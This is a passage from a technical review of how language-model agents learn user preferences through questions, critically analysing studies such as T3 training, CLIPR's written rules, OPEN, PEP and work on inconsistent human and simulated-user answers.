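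T3 ends a training dialogue when the stated weights move away from the true ones twice in a row. All three models trained with it beat the untrained one, GSPO by 28 points and GRPO by only 5, which could be chance.

#### Why plain training made the model worse

Zou and colleagues don't explain the drop. The cause could be the one in their general account, that drifting beliefs lower the credit for good early questions. The improvement with T3 is consistent with this.

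Unstable training is another possible explanation. Across the tasks, rewards under the plain methods tended to collapse after some initial progress. A model that improved and then collapsed would finish below its starting point, and its final score wouldn't show the earlier gain.

GRPO and GSPO also make it hard to recover from a collapse. If all five dialogues with the same user fail, their rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from that user. Assuming that all users are equally difficult, this would happen for about 20% of users at the untrained model's success rate of 27.67%, and for about 53% at a success rate of 12%. PPO doesn't rely on comparing dialogues with the same user, which may be why it fell least.

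T3 may help in film recommendation by adding a training signal about the agent's weight estimates, which has little to do with drifting beliefs. The reward in this task depends only on the chosen film, so plain training doesn't directly distinguish a good estimate from a bad one, whereas the reward in preference estimation already depends on how close the agent's weights are to the true ones. T3 uses the true weights on every turn to decide whether to cut off a dialogue. A dialogue that is cut off never reaches the recommendation and presumably receives no reward, so the model learns indirectly to avoid updates that make its estimate worse.

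This would explain why T3 added 14 to 41 points on film recommendation but only 1 to 7 on preference estimation. One could test this by stopping the film dialogues at random instead, which should help about as much if the benefit came only from shorter dialogues. Zou and colleagues ran that comparison on two other tasks but not on film recommendation.

#### Why Gemini recommends better than it estimates

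Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right film in 83% of episodes, but its stated weights passed the similarity test in only 17%. Qwen trained with GSPO and T3 passed the similarity test in 62% of episodes but named the right film in only 56%.

An agent can fail the similarity test and still recommend well. In the three-film example, an agent that concluded that only pace matters would state weights of (1, 0, 0). Their cosine similarity with the true weights is 0.83, so the agent would fail the test, but it would still correctly recommend A. Gemini may exaggerate the differences between the weights while ordering the most important ones correctly.

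Gemini also reasons better than a 7-billion-parameter model, and on the last turn a model must multiply and add correctly for every film on the list.

The lists were probably easy. On the original benchmark, Gemini's pick ranked seventh out of 40 on average after ten questions. Here it found the exact favourite 83% of the time with about half as many turns, which would be hard to explain unless the lists were shorter or had clearer favourites. The published instructions have a placeholder instead of the list of unseen films, so it is unclear how often a random pick would succeed. If the lists contained ten films, for instance, GRPO's 12% would be close to chance.

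### Changing the films used for questions

Zou and colleagues also tested their PPO agents under conditions that differed from training, but on preference estimation and not on film recommendation. The tests therefore measure how well the agents estimate weights from unfamiliar sets of seen films. They don't show whether those weights lead to good recommendations. The agents trained with ten reference films whose scores came from a uniform distribution, and the first test varied the number of films:

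| Reference films | PPO | PPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.0 | 44.3 |
| 10 (as in training) | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| 15 | 39.3 | 47.0 |
| 20 | 41.0 | 53.7 |
| 30 | 42.3 | 46.3 |

T3 was ahead in every row, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence that it makes agents more robust. But every row compares the same two trained models, so the rows aren't independent evidence. If one model came from a lucky training run, it would probably be ahead in every row.

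The plain PPO agent's scores are suspiciously stable. Questions about five films can cover at most half of the directions in which eight weights could vary, so an agent that relied on the user's answers should do noticeably worse with five films than with ten or more. The plain PPO agent lost only 2 points, less than the standard error of a single score. An agent that ignored the answers and always stated similar weights would be just as stable. The T3 agent lost 4.7 points, which could also be due to chance.

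Zou and colleagues suggest that about 20 films is best because too few leave the weights ambiguous and too many add redundant comparisons. They support this by counting how often the T3 rule would end a dialogue. As the list grew from ten films to 30, the rate rose from 51% to 57% for the 7-billion-parameter model and from 38% to 46% for the 32-billion-parameter model. This suggests longer lists are somewhat harder for models. The evidence for a peak at 20 films is weaker, because 53.7 and 49.0 don't differ clearly with 300 dialogues each.

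In the second test, they changed the distribution of the reference films' scores:

| Distribution of scores | PPO | PPO with T3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (as in training) | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| "Min-max" | 45.7 | 56.0 |
| "Max" | 50.7 | 61.3 |

Judging by the labels, scores are concentrated at both ends of the range in one distribution and at the top in the other. Both agents did better with these unfamiliar distributions than with the one they trained on, so the change made the task easier, at least for these agents, possibly because extreme scores make the differences between films more obvious. The result shows that the films had some effect on the weights the agents stated, but it doesn't show that the user's answers did.

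### Shuffling the scores among the titles

An agent can apply its weights to new films only if it reads their scores. When Li and colleagues shuffled the scores among the titles, the untrained 8-billion-parameter Llama often still chose the same title.

They ran the same test on the students trained only on actions, and also recorded how often a student followed the scores of its original pick to their new title:

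| Model | Kept the title | Followed the scores | Chose a third title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 38–42% | not reported | not reported |
| Action-only students | 7–25% | 4–22% | 66–81% |

Two independent random picks would keep the title about 2.5% of the time and follow the scores equally often. Training therefore made the students less likely to stay with particular titles, but it didn't teach them to calculate utilities. In most episodes they switched to a film that matched neither the old title nor the old scores.

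A third title is harder to interpret than the other two outcomes, because a student might try to use the scores but be influenced by a film's position in the list, or make different errors once the rows have moved. But on the shuffled lists, the students were right no more often than chance. If they had been reading the scores even roughly, their success rate should have stayed about the same, because the shuffled lists contained the same 40 sets of scores.

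Li and colleagues don't report this test for the students that write down their weights and a score for each film. Those students would probably follow the scores much more closely, since they nearly always recommend the top film on their own list. They could still copy a score to the wrong title, which the shuffle would help reveal.

The benchmark's films are invented, so their titles add no information to the table. Real titles would complicate the test because a language model might know something relevant about the films that the eight scores leave out. A recommendation that ignored the title could then be worse.

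### Storing preferences as written rules

Weights are of little use when the options have no attribute scores or when the attributes change. CLIPR, the system in Hyk and Saisubramanian's *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (2026), stores what an agent has learned as a short list of plain-language rules. It is for requests that several actions would satisfy. For example, if someone asks for a drink to go with a sandwich, iced tea, water and coffee are all reasonable, but the user may always want something cold.

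CLIPR doesn't ask pairwise questions. It works as follows:

1. The language model reads a small set of example requests with their possible actions, but without the user's choices. It looks for respects in which the actions differ and about which the user hasn't yet expressed a preference.
2. It asks an open-ended question about one of them, such as whether the user prefers healthy snacks or indulgent ones. It repeats this until it judges that it knows enough or reaches a limit.
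3. It turns the conversation into numbered rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold" and "Avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch".
4. It uses the rules to choose actions and keeps track of how often the user accepts them. If accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask the user another question and propose a revised rule.
5. It adopts the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on decisions that the user has already judged.

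A weighted sum of separate attributes can't express the rule about caffeine, because that rule depends on the time of day. A rule such as "prefer healthier options" can also apply to a food never mentioned in the conversation, if the language model can estimate how healthy it is. Written rules can therefore apply to some new attributes and domains that a list of weights doesn't cover.

However, rules usually don't specify how much of one quality the user would give up for another. In the film example, someone might summarize the user's preferences as two rules: prefer faster films and, when the pace is similar, prefer more visual detail. These rules favour Q over P, because Q's pace score is 0.9 and P's is 0.7. But the user prefers P, because its much greater visual detail makes up for the slower pace. A language model might make that trade-off anyway, but without guidance from the rules.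 The loss bound also has no counterpart for written rules, because nobody can measure the distance between a rule and the user's real preference.

#### Tests with simulated users

Hyk and Saisubramanian tested CLIPR on three sets of household tasks, with a language model playing a user who had a fixed list of preferences. They compared it with several methods, including GATE, which also asks open-ended questions but consults the raw transcript instead of writing rules. The figures are the percentages of correct choices, averaged over four language models:

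| Task set | CLIPR | GATE | No information about preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbiK (kitchen tasks) | 83.3 | 64.0 | 50.3 |
| Housekeep (where to put objects) | 47.8 | 33.8 | 28.0 |
| Mobile Manipulation (fetching items) | 67.1 | 60.3 | 30.8 |

Hyk and Saisubramanian attribute CLIPR's advantage over GATE to its explicit rules. But CLIPR also learned from the user's verdicts on its choices and could ask further questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing rules. A fairer test would give GATE the same feedback or switch off CLIPR's revisions.

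The score on Housekeep is probably low because a few short, general rules can't summarize many of the simulated user's preferences. The user has a favourite place for each kind of object, such as a top cabinet for pans, and many of these preferences are unrelated to each other.

One practical advantage is that anyone can read the rules and pass them to another system. When one language model used rules that another had written, its accuracy often stayed about as high and sometimes improved, although this varied with the task and the pair of models.

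The check on revisions worked only partly. In one experiment, where the simulated user deliberately gave misleading answers to CLIPR's follow-up questions, CLIPR still accepted 8 of the 33 revisions proposed across the three task sets. A bad rule can pass the check if none of the decisions judged so far involve it. Even so, the check improved average accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points compared with accepting every revision.

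#### The study with 30 people

Hyk and Saisubramanian also ran a study in which 30 people aged 18 to 30 each used CLIPR, GATE and CIPHER. CLIPR and GATE began by asking up to five open-ended questions about kitchen preferences, while CIPHER learned from the user's corrections after each decision. The methods then chose actions in 14 scenarios similar to the examples and 41 that the researchers classed as out of distribution. Some of these changed the social setting or the time of day, others introduced new objects or dietary restrictions, and others had nothing to do with kitchens but tested the same underlying preference.

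| Scenarios | CLIPR | GATE | CIPHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the examples | 84.0% | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Out of distribution | 87.3% | 85.3% | 80.5% |

CLIPR was significantly better than both CIPHER and GATE on the familiar scenarios, but on the other scenarios its lead over GATE shrank to 2 points and was no longer significant. Participants rated CLIPR as less frustrating and said it took less effort, and 29 of the 30 agreed that its rules described their preferences accurately.

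All three methods did better on the unfamiliar scenarios than on the familiar ones, which suggests that the unfamiliar ones were easier. A test with simulated users supports this. Language models with no information about the user's preferences chose correctly in 55.4% of the familiar scenarios and 78.7% of the unfamiliar ones. Common sense was apparently enough for most of the unfamiliar scenarios, so a method could gain less there from knowing the user. In the same test, CLIPR outscored the models with no information by 39 points on the familiar scenarios and 19 on the unfamiliar ones.

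The 55 scenarios also changed the setting more than the preferences. They all drew on the same seven preferences, such as hot or cold drinks and healthy or indulgent food, which the example scenarios also covered. The study therefore shows that an agent can use rules to apply a known preference in a new situation, at least when the situation isn't too difficult. It doesn't test what happens when a choice depends on a preference the agent never asked about. The single out-of-distribution score also combines all kinds of change, so it's unclear whether the rules worked as well outside the kitchen as with new foods inside it.

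## Real users: where the attributes come from and how answers mislead

The film task gives the agent a complete table of attribute scores and a user whose answers always follow one weight vector. With real users, someone has to decide which attributes matter and score every option on them. People's answers also vary from day to day and depend on what they have just seen.

### Asking a language model to name the attributes

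An early attempt to fill in the missing table was OPEN, a system that Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. It uses GPT-4 for language and a Bayesian program for the arithmetic. To recommend news articles, it goes through these steps:

1. GPT-4 lists ten attributes, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them by likely importance.
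2. The program draws a sample of possible weight vectors. Weights can be negative, and they vary more widely for attributes that GPT-4 ranked higher.
3. The program considers imaginary articles that each have two of the ten attributes. This gives 990 possible pairs, and it picks the one with the highest expected information gain.
4. GPT-4 words the comparison as an ordinary question and invents an example article for each side.
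5. The program updates its belief from the answer, using the Bradley–Terry model.
6. To predict a choice between two real articles, GPT-4 scores both on the ten attributes and the program applies the weights.

Handa and colleagues recruited about 40 people for each of six conditions. Participants answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two real *New York Times* articles in each of 15 pairs, seeing only the headlines and opening lines. The main measure was how far a system's accuracy on those pairs rose above its starting level, with more credit for early gains.

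The complete system improved most. The improvement was smaller when GPT-4 made the predictions from the same questions and answers, and when the program made them but GPT-4 chose the pairs. GPT-4 did better with its own open-ended questions than with pairwise ones, but not as well as the complete system. Participants gave much less useful answers when the questions were worded as bare lists of attributes that they had to interpret themselves.

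The measure may favour the program somewhat. The program's weights start centred on zero, so its first predictions are close to guesses. GPT-4 might predict some choices correctly before it receives any answers, which would leave it less room to improve.

Handa and colleagues also asked participants to rank the ten attributes by importance. Predictions from these rankings were clearly worse than those from the inferred weights. A ranking doesn't show how much more one attribute matters than another, and people may rank an attribute highly because they dislike it. Participants were also poor judges of the questions. They thought GPT-4's own pairwise questions had covered their preferences well, but were much less convinced after seeing the real articles.

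OPEN uses the same ten attributes for the whole conversation. If GPT-4 leaves out an attribute a reader cares about, no question can reveal it, and the program will credit its effect to other attributes that tend to occur with it.

### Compressing a long list of attributes

Property listings have the opposite problem. They have many attributes, and several overlap. In *Supporting High-Stakes Decision Making Through Interactive Preference Elicitation in the Latent Space*, Eichelbeck, Voigt and Althoff (2026) trained a neural network called an autoencoder on 12 attributes of nearly 95,000 homes in Madrid. It learned to compress each home's attributes into six numbers, from which it could approximately rebuild the original 12.

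A language model first interviews the user, ranks the attributes by how much they matter to the user, and notes hard limits, such as a maximum rent. The system draws a set of weights that fits the ranking, uses it to answer five practice comparisons, and trains its first model of the user on those answers. It then asks the user 25 real questions using preferential Bayesian optimization, which looks for the best option through pairwise questions. The model of the user is a flexible curve over the six compressed numbers, so it doesn't assume utility is linear.

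Language models also played the users in the main test. These are the percentages of pairs of homes that each version put in the right order after the last question:

| Starting information | Attributes | Correct order |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, hand-written weights | Original 12 | 53.9% |
| Fixed, hand-written weights | Compressed to 6 | 60.5% |
| Weights stated by the language model after the interview | Compressed to 6 | 48.8% |
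| Weights drawn to fit the language model's ranking | Compressed to 6 | 61.3% |

Compression clearly helped. It is less clear that the interview did, because the fixed weights performed almost as well as the weights based on the ranking, and the difference was well within the margin of error. Using the weights that the language model stated directly hurt performance, and that version still did no better than chance after 25 questions.

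Even the best version's accuracy is modest, since random guessing would be right half the time. The flexible model has more to learn than a linear one, and its questions are chosen to find the best home, while this test scores it on pairs of random homes. Eichelbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated users may also have been inconsistent.

### Learning from other people's choices

Attributes can also come from data about earlier users. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) did this for chatbot answers in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*. Their data is a table with a row for each user, a column for each pair of answers, and the user's preference in each cell. A neural network learns to give every answer a few scores, and each user gets a weight for each score. Training adjusts the network and the weights so that each user's weighted sum of the scores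 predicts their choices in the table.

The scores have no preset meanings, and the choices don't determine any, because one could mix the scores together in any reversible way, adjust the weights to match, and get exactly the same predictions. The attributes therefore need names afterwards. GPT-4 named them by looking at the answers with the highest and lowest scores, using labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

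For a new user, the scores are already fixed and only the weights are unknown, as in the film task. In simulations, 15 questions about the pairs with the most uncertain outcomes gave the same accuracy as more than 40 questions about random pairs.

Shenfeld and colleagues then tested the method on 28 volunteers. Each compared 30 pairs of answers without knowing that the system learned only from the first 15. Each of the other 15 pairs contained GPT-4o's default answer and one adapted to the volunteer's estimated weights. Volunteers chose the adapted answer 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%).

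This is some of the best evidence that linear utilities are useful with real people, especially since the attributes came from simulated users. But some of the adapted answers may have been better for almost everyone, whatever their weights. Showing volunteers answers adapted to someone else's weights would separate any general improvement from the benefit of personalization.

#### Guessing preferences the agent never asked about

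Data from earlier users can also show which preferences tend to go together. PEP, a system described in *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026), learns these links from complete preference profiles. Each task has 20 to 30 criteria for a good answer, but a typical user cares about only two to four. PEP asks directly about five criteria, one at a time, and predicts the rest. For example, if a user rejects a conversational tone, PEP infers that they probably want formal definitions and asks about those next.

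The test covered medical, mathematical, commonsense and social questions with simulated users. A score of 0 means the final answer suited the user no better than a generic one, and 100 means it was as good as an answer based on their full profile. These are averages over the four areas:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| PEP | 80.8 |
| Average preferences of earlier users, no questions | 75.5 |
| Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 68.5 |
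| Prompted language model | 25.3 |

PEP's 5-point lead over asking nothing is a better measure of the questions' value than the 12-point lead over reinforcement learning that Bose and colleagues emphasize. Most of PEP's score comes from knowing what people usually want. In another experiment, five well-chosen questions closed 24% of the gap between the average profile and the user's true one, five random questions closed 21%, and questions without the learned links closed very little. As with the Bayesian agents on the film task, drawing better conclusions from the answers mattered more than choosing better questions.

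A system that learns from earlier users may misjudge unusual ones. The system in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* guards against this by using what it learned from earlier users only while doing so predicts completed users' choices better than learning about each user from scratch. In a simulated population whose members had nothing in common, the system without this check lost 13% more utility than one that ignored other users. With the check, the two did about equally well.

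### When people change their answers

Even when an agent uses the right attributes, a person may answer the same question differently on another day. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six comparisons appeared in every session, with the layout rearranged.

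In the larger study, 52 people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed about the patients. When opinion was divided, they gave a different one 12% to 14% of the time. Only five people never changed an answer. People took longer over the answers that went against their usual choice, so carelessness doesn't seem to be the reason for the changes.

These changes were more common when a participant's fitted weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Under that model, if someone picks their preferred option 86% of the time, the utility gap between the options is about 1.8 times the temperature, or 0.18 at the temperature of 0.1 that Li and colleagues assumed for the film task. A softened likelihood like theirs would suit a person better than it suits the benchmark's simulated user.

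Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate linear model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person predicted the same choice. They did the same for an artificial participant that always followed a fixed list of rules.

| Models compared, larger study | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Different people | 77.7% |
| Same person, different sessions | 82.7% |
| Artificial participant, different sessions | 89.3% |

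Two models of the same person agreed only slightly more often than models of two different people. The artificial participant always followed the same rules, yet its models still disagreed on about 11% of choices. Those rules rank the attributes strictly, which a linear model can reproduce with sufficiently unequal weights, so the disagreement probably comes from having only about 60 answers per session. More than half of the apparent inconsistency in people could therefore come from limited data.

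### Choices that depend on context

Random slips tend to cancel out over many questions. Three classic findings concern errors that may not.

**Intransitive choice.** In 1969 Amos Tversky offered students a series of gambles in which the chance of winning rose slightly at each step while the prize fell slightly. When choosing between neighbouring gambles, they tended to overlook the small difference in odds and take the larger prize. When choosing between the first and the last, they found the difference in odds too large to overlook and took the better odds, so their choices formed a cycle.

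If a user prefers film A to B, B to C, and C to A, no weight vector fits all three answers. The three attribute differences add up to zero, so the three utility gaps can't all be positive. An agent that discards inconsistent weights has none left. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the best fit makes all three films equally good. For the films in the running example, that means equal weights, which was the agent's guess before it asked the three questions.

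This is probably uncommon. Tversky selected his eight participants because they seemed prone to it. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) cites later work which found that circular preferences mostly involve options of nearly equal value, and that serious violations are rare once the analysis allows for random error.

Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto showed in 1982 that adding a decoy, an option hardly anyone wants, can change which of the other options people choose. If film A is fast and film B is full of dialogue, the decoy could be a slightly slower version of A. It is clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, and adding it makes A more popular. In a linear model, a third film has no effect on whether A beats B, so an agent that used one to learn from these choices would put too much weight on pace.

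A pairwise question has only two options, so it can't include a decoy, but earlier questions can have a similar effect. Itamar Simonson and Tversky found in 1992 that people's choice between two products depended on the trade-offs between attributes in the pairs they had seen before. The order of an agent's questions could therefore shift the weights it infers. Decoys can also affect the final choice if the agent offers a shortlist. It is uncertain how much decoys matter in practice, because later experiments often failed to find the effect when people saw pictures or tried the products instead of reading numbers.

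**Preferences formed during questioning.** People often have no settled view on a trade-off until someone asks. In a 2003 study by Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, students first considered whether they would buy a product at a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number. Those with high digits then offered considerably more for it. Yet most students offered more for the better of two similar products, so comparisons may be more stable than stated prices.

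Choosing may change what people like. In 1956 Jack Brehm found that people rated an item higher after choosing it and rated the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out in 2010 that this would happen even if nobody's preferences had changed, because a choice also reveals a preference that the first rating measured imperfectly. Similarly, if a user's answers increasingly favour fast films, an agent can't easily tell whether its questions revealed that taste or helped to create it. The fitted weights will describe the session well in either case, but a taste that the questions created may be gone a week later.

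### A user with a minimum requirement

A perfectly consistent user can also mislead the agent if their utility isn't linear. For example, someone might not enjoy any film with a dialogue score below 0.3 but, among the rest, care only about pace.

| Film | Pace | Dialogue | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| F (seen) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| G (seen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| H (seen) | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| M (unseen) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
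| N (unseen) | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The agent asks "G over F?" and "H over F?", and the user says yes to both. In a linear model, the first answer means that dialogue counts for at least 1.67 times as much as pace, and the second doesn't narrow the weights any further. If all weights between 0 and 1 were equally likely at the start, the remaining ones average 0.20 for pace and 0.67 for dialogue. These averages fit both answers, but they give M a utility of 0.43 and N 0.66, so the agent recommends N, although the user would much prefer M.

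In answer to a third question, the user prefers G to H, which in a linear model means that pace counts for at least 1.5 times as much as dialogue. No pair of non-negative weights satisfies both conditions. A Bradley–Terry agent with a temperature of 0.1 treats the conflict as an answering error, and its average weights are roughly (0.3, 0.6), so it still recommends N. The single best-fitting vector gives pace zero weight, although pace is the only thing this user cares about once a film has enough dialogue.

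More questions of the same kind may not help, because the answers involving F keep pulling the weights towards dialogue. The agent needs a different description of the films. If it knew about the minimum, it could set F aside, and the preference for G over H would be enough to recommend M. It could also add a heavily weighted yes-or-no attribute for "has enough dialogue", which would make utility close enough to linear to rank these films correctly. The interview in the housing study asks about limits of this kind, such as the highest acceptable rent.

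Random slips should occur mostly between options of similar utility, as they did in the kidney study. If a user repeatedly contradicts the model where it predicts a clear winner, the model's formula is more likely to be wrong than the user's answers.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* gives a rough estimate of how much is lost by assuming a linear utility in one setting. For each simulated student, the researchers used full knowledge of the student's preferences to search for the linear utility that would choose the best teaching styles. It closed 81% to 85% of the gap between random and optimal choices. The actual system, which had to learn from the students' choices, closed 44% to 48%. At least in this setting, learning the weights was a bigger problem than the linear formula.

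### Simulated users who contradict themselves

Researchers have tested most of these systems only on simulated users. Users simulated by a formula answer too consistently, so researchers often use a language model to simulate them instead. Ford and colleagues tested whether the preferences that language models express on someone's behalf are consistent with one another.

Suppose a model reads a description of a traveller and estimates that they would pay at most $300 for one hotel room and $240 for another. If both rooms cost $200, the second would have to become $60 cheaper for the traveller to find them equally attractive. The experiment tested whether the model's direct estimate of that price change matched the one implied by its first two estimates. It used flights, apartments and hotels, and tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each model answered each question 15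 times, and the comparison used the averages so that random variation wouldn't count as a contradiction.

All six models gave inconsistent answers. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different results for 42% to 88% of the pairs and clearly favoured opposite options for 2% to 12.5%. The researchers fitted a set of dollar values to each model's answers. The remaining error was 2% to 6% of the typical price for flights and apartments, and 19% to 45% for hotels. Every item could have its own value, so a linear formula did not cause this error, but the analysis did assume that each extra dollar of price lowers utility by the same amount.

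These questions asked for amounts of money, so the results may not carry over fully to yes-or-no comparisons. People also give different valuations when the wording changes, and the study didn't measure whether models are less consistent than people. But the contradictions weaken any test in which a language model plays the user, including the housing study and the film test of BED-LLM. A simulated user may have no stable weights for the agent to find, and an agent that predicts its answers well may have learned the model's habits instead of anything about people.

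As a precaution, *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* presented every pair of answers to its simulated students in both orders and with both sets of labels, and averaged the results. Two of the researchers also judged 204 of the comparisons. The language model simulating the students agreed with them 74% and 73% of the time, while they agreed with each other 70% of the time. This makes the model a reasonable stand-in for a person guessing what a student would like, but no real students took part.

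### Checking and correcting the weights

A noise model accounts for occasional mistakes in a user's answers, but not for the effects of decoys or minimum requirements. It can hide those effects by treating systematic conflicts in the answers as random error.

Held-out comparisons can reveal such problems. The agent sets aside some of the user's answers, fits the weights to the rest, and checks how well those weights predict the held-out answers. Shenfeld and colleagues kept half of each volunteer's comparisons for evaluation, and *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) likewise separates the comparisons used to infer a user's preferences from those used to test them. The check works better for comparing methods across many users than for assessing one user, because accuracy measured on only five held-out answers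 has a standard error of about 20 percentage points. It also misses preferences that the questioning created, unless the held-out answers come from a later session.

Representing uncertainty helps too. In the housing study, the language model's single set of weights did much worse than random weights that fit its ranking. An agent could also tell the user which weights it is unsure of, though these studies didn't test whether that improves people's choices.

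#### Showing people the weights in words

Users can correct mistakes directly if they can read what the agent has inferred. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) presents a way to make this possible. A language model reads many pairs of options and lists reasons for choosing each side. It groups the reasons into about ten named dimensions, such as "emotional depth" for films, and judges which options score higher on each. The system represents each option as a vector, a long list of numbers, and the method finds the direction in that vector space that best matches each dimension.

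Two preregistered experiments tested the method on moral dilemmas, with 450 people, and on films, with 449. Each participant made 20 choices. One group only chose. After every choice, the other two groups also saw three statements about what the choice suggested, for instance that they love action. One of these groups could keep or remove each statement, and the other could change it on a five-step scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how many percentage points each step added to the accuracy of predictions about choices left out of the fitting:

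| Change | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding keep-or-remove feedback | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding feedback on the five-step scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Sensible attributes produced the largest gain, even before users gave feedback. Feedback added less, and for films the keep-or-remove version added nothing. Feedback helped most when the system had seen only a few choices, as is usual for an agent with ten questions. The gains from feedback also depend on how heavily the system relies on what people say. The live version relied on it too heavily, so the researchers tuned this afterwards using other participants' data.

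This fits with OPEN, where people's own rankings gave poor predictions. People can probably recognize a wrong statement about a choice they just made more easily than they can rank ten attributes from scratch.

In every case, participants preferred the corrected profiles to profiles based on choices alone, even in the film group where keep-or-remove feedback had not improved the predictions. This may be because they recognized their own corrections. A user's approval is therefore weak evidence that the weights are right. The same caution applies to CLIPR, whose users endorsed its written rules.
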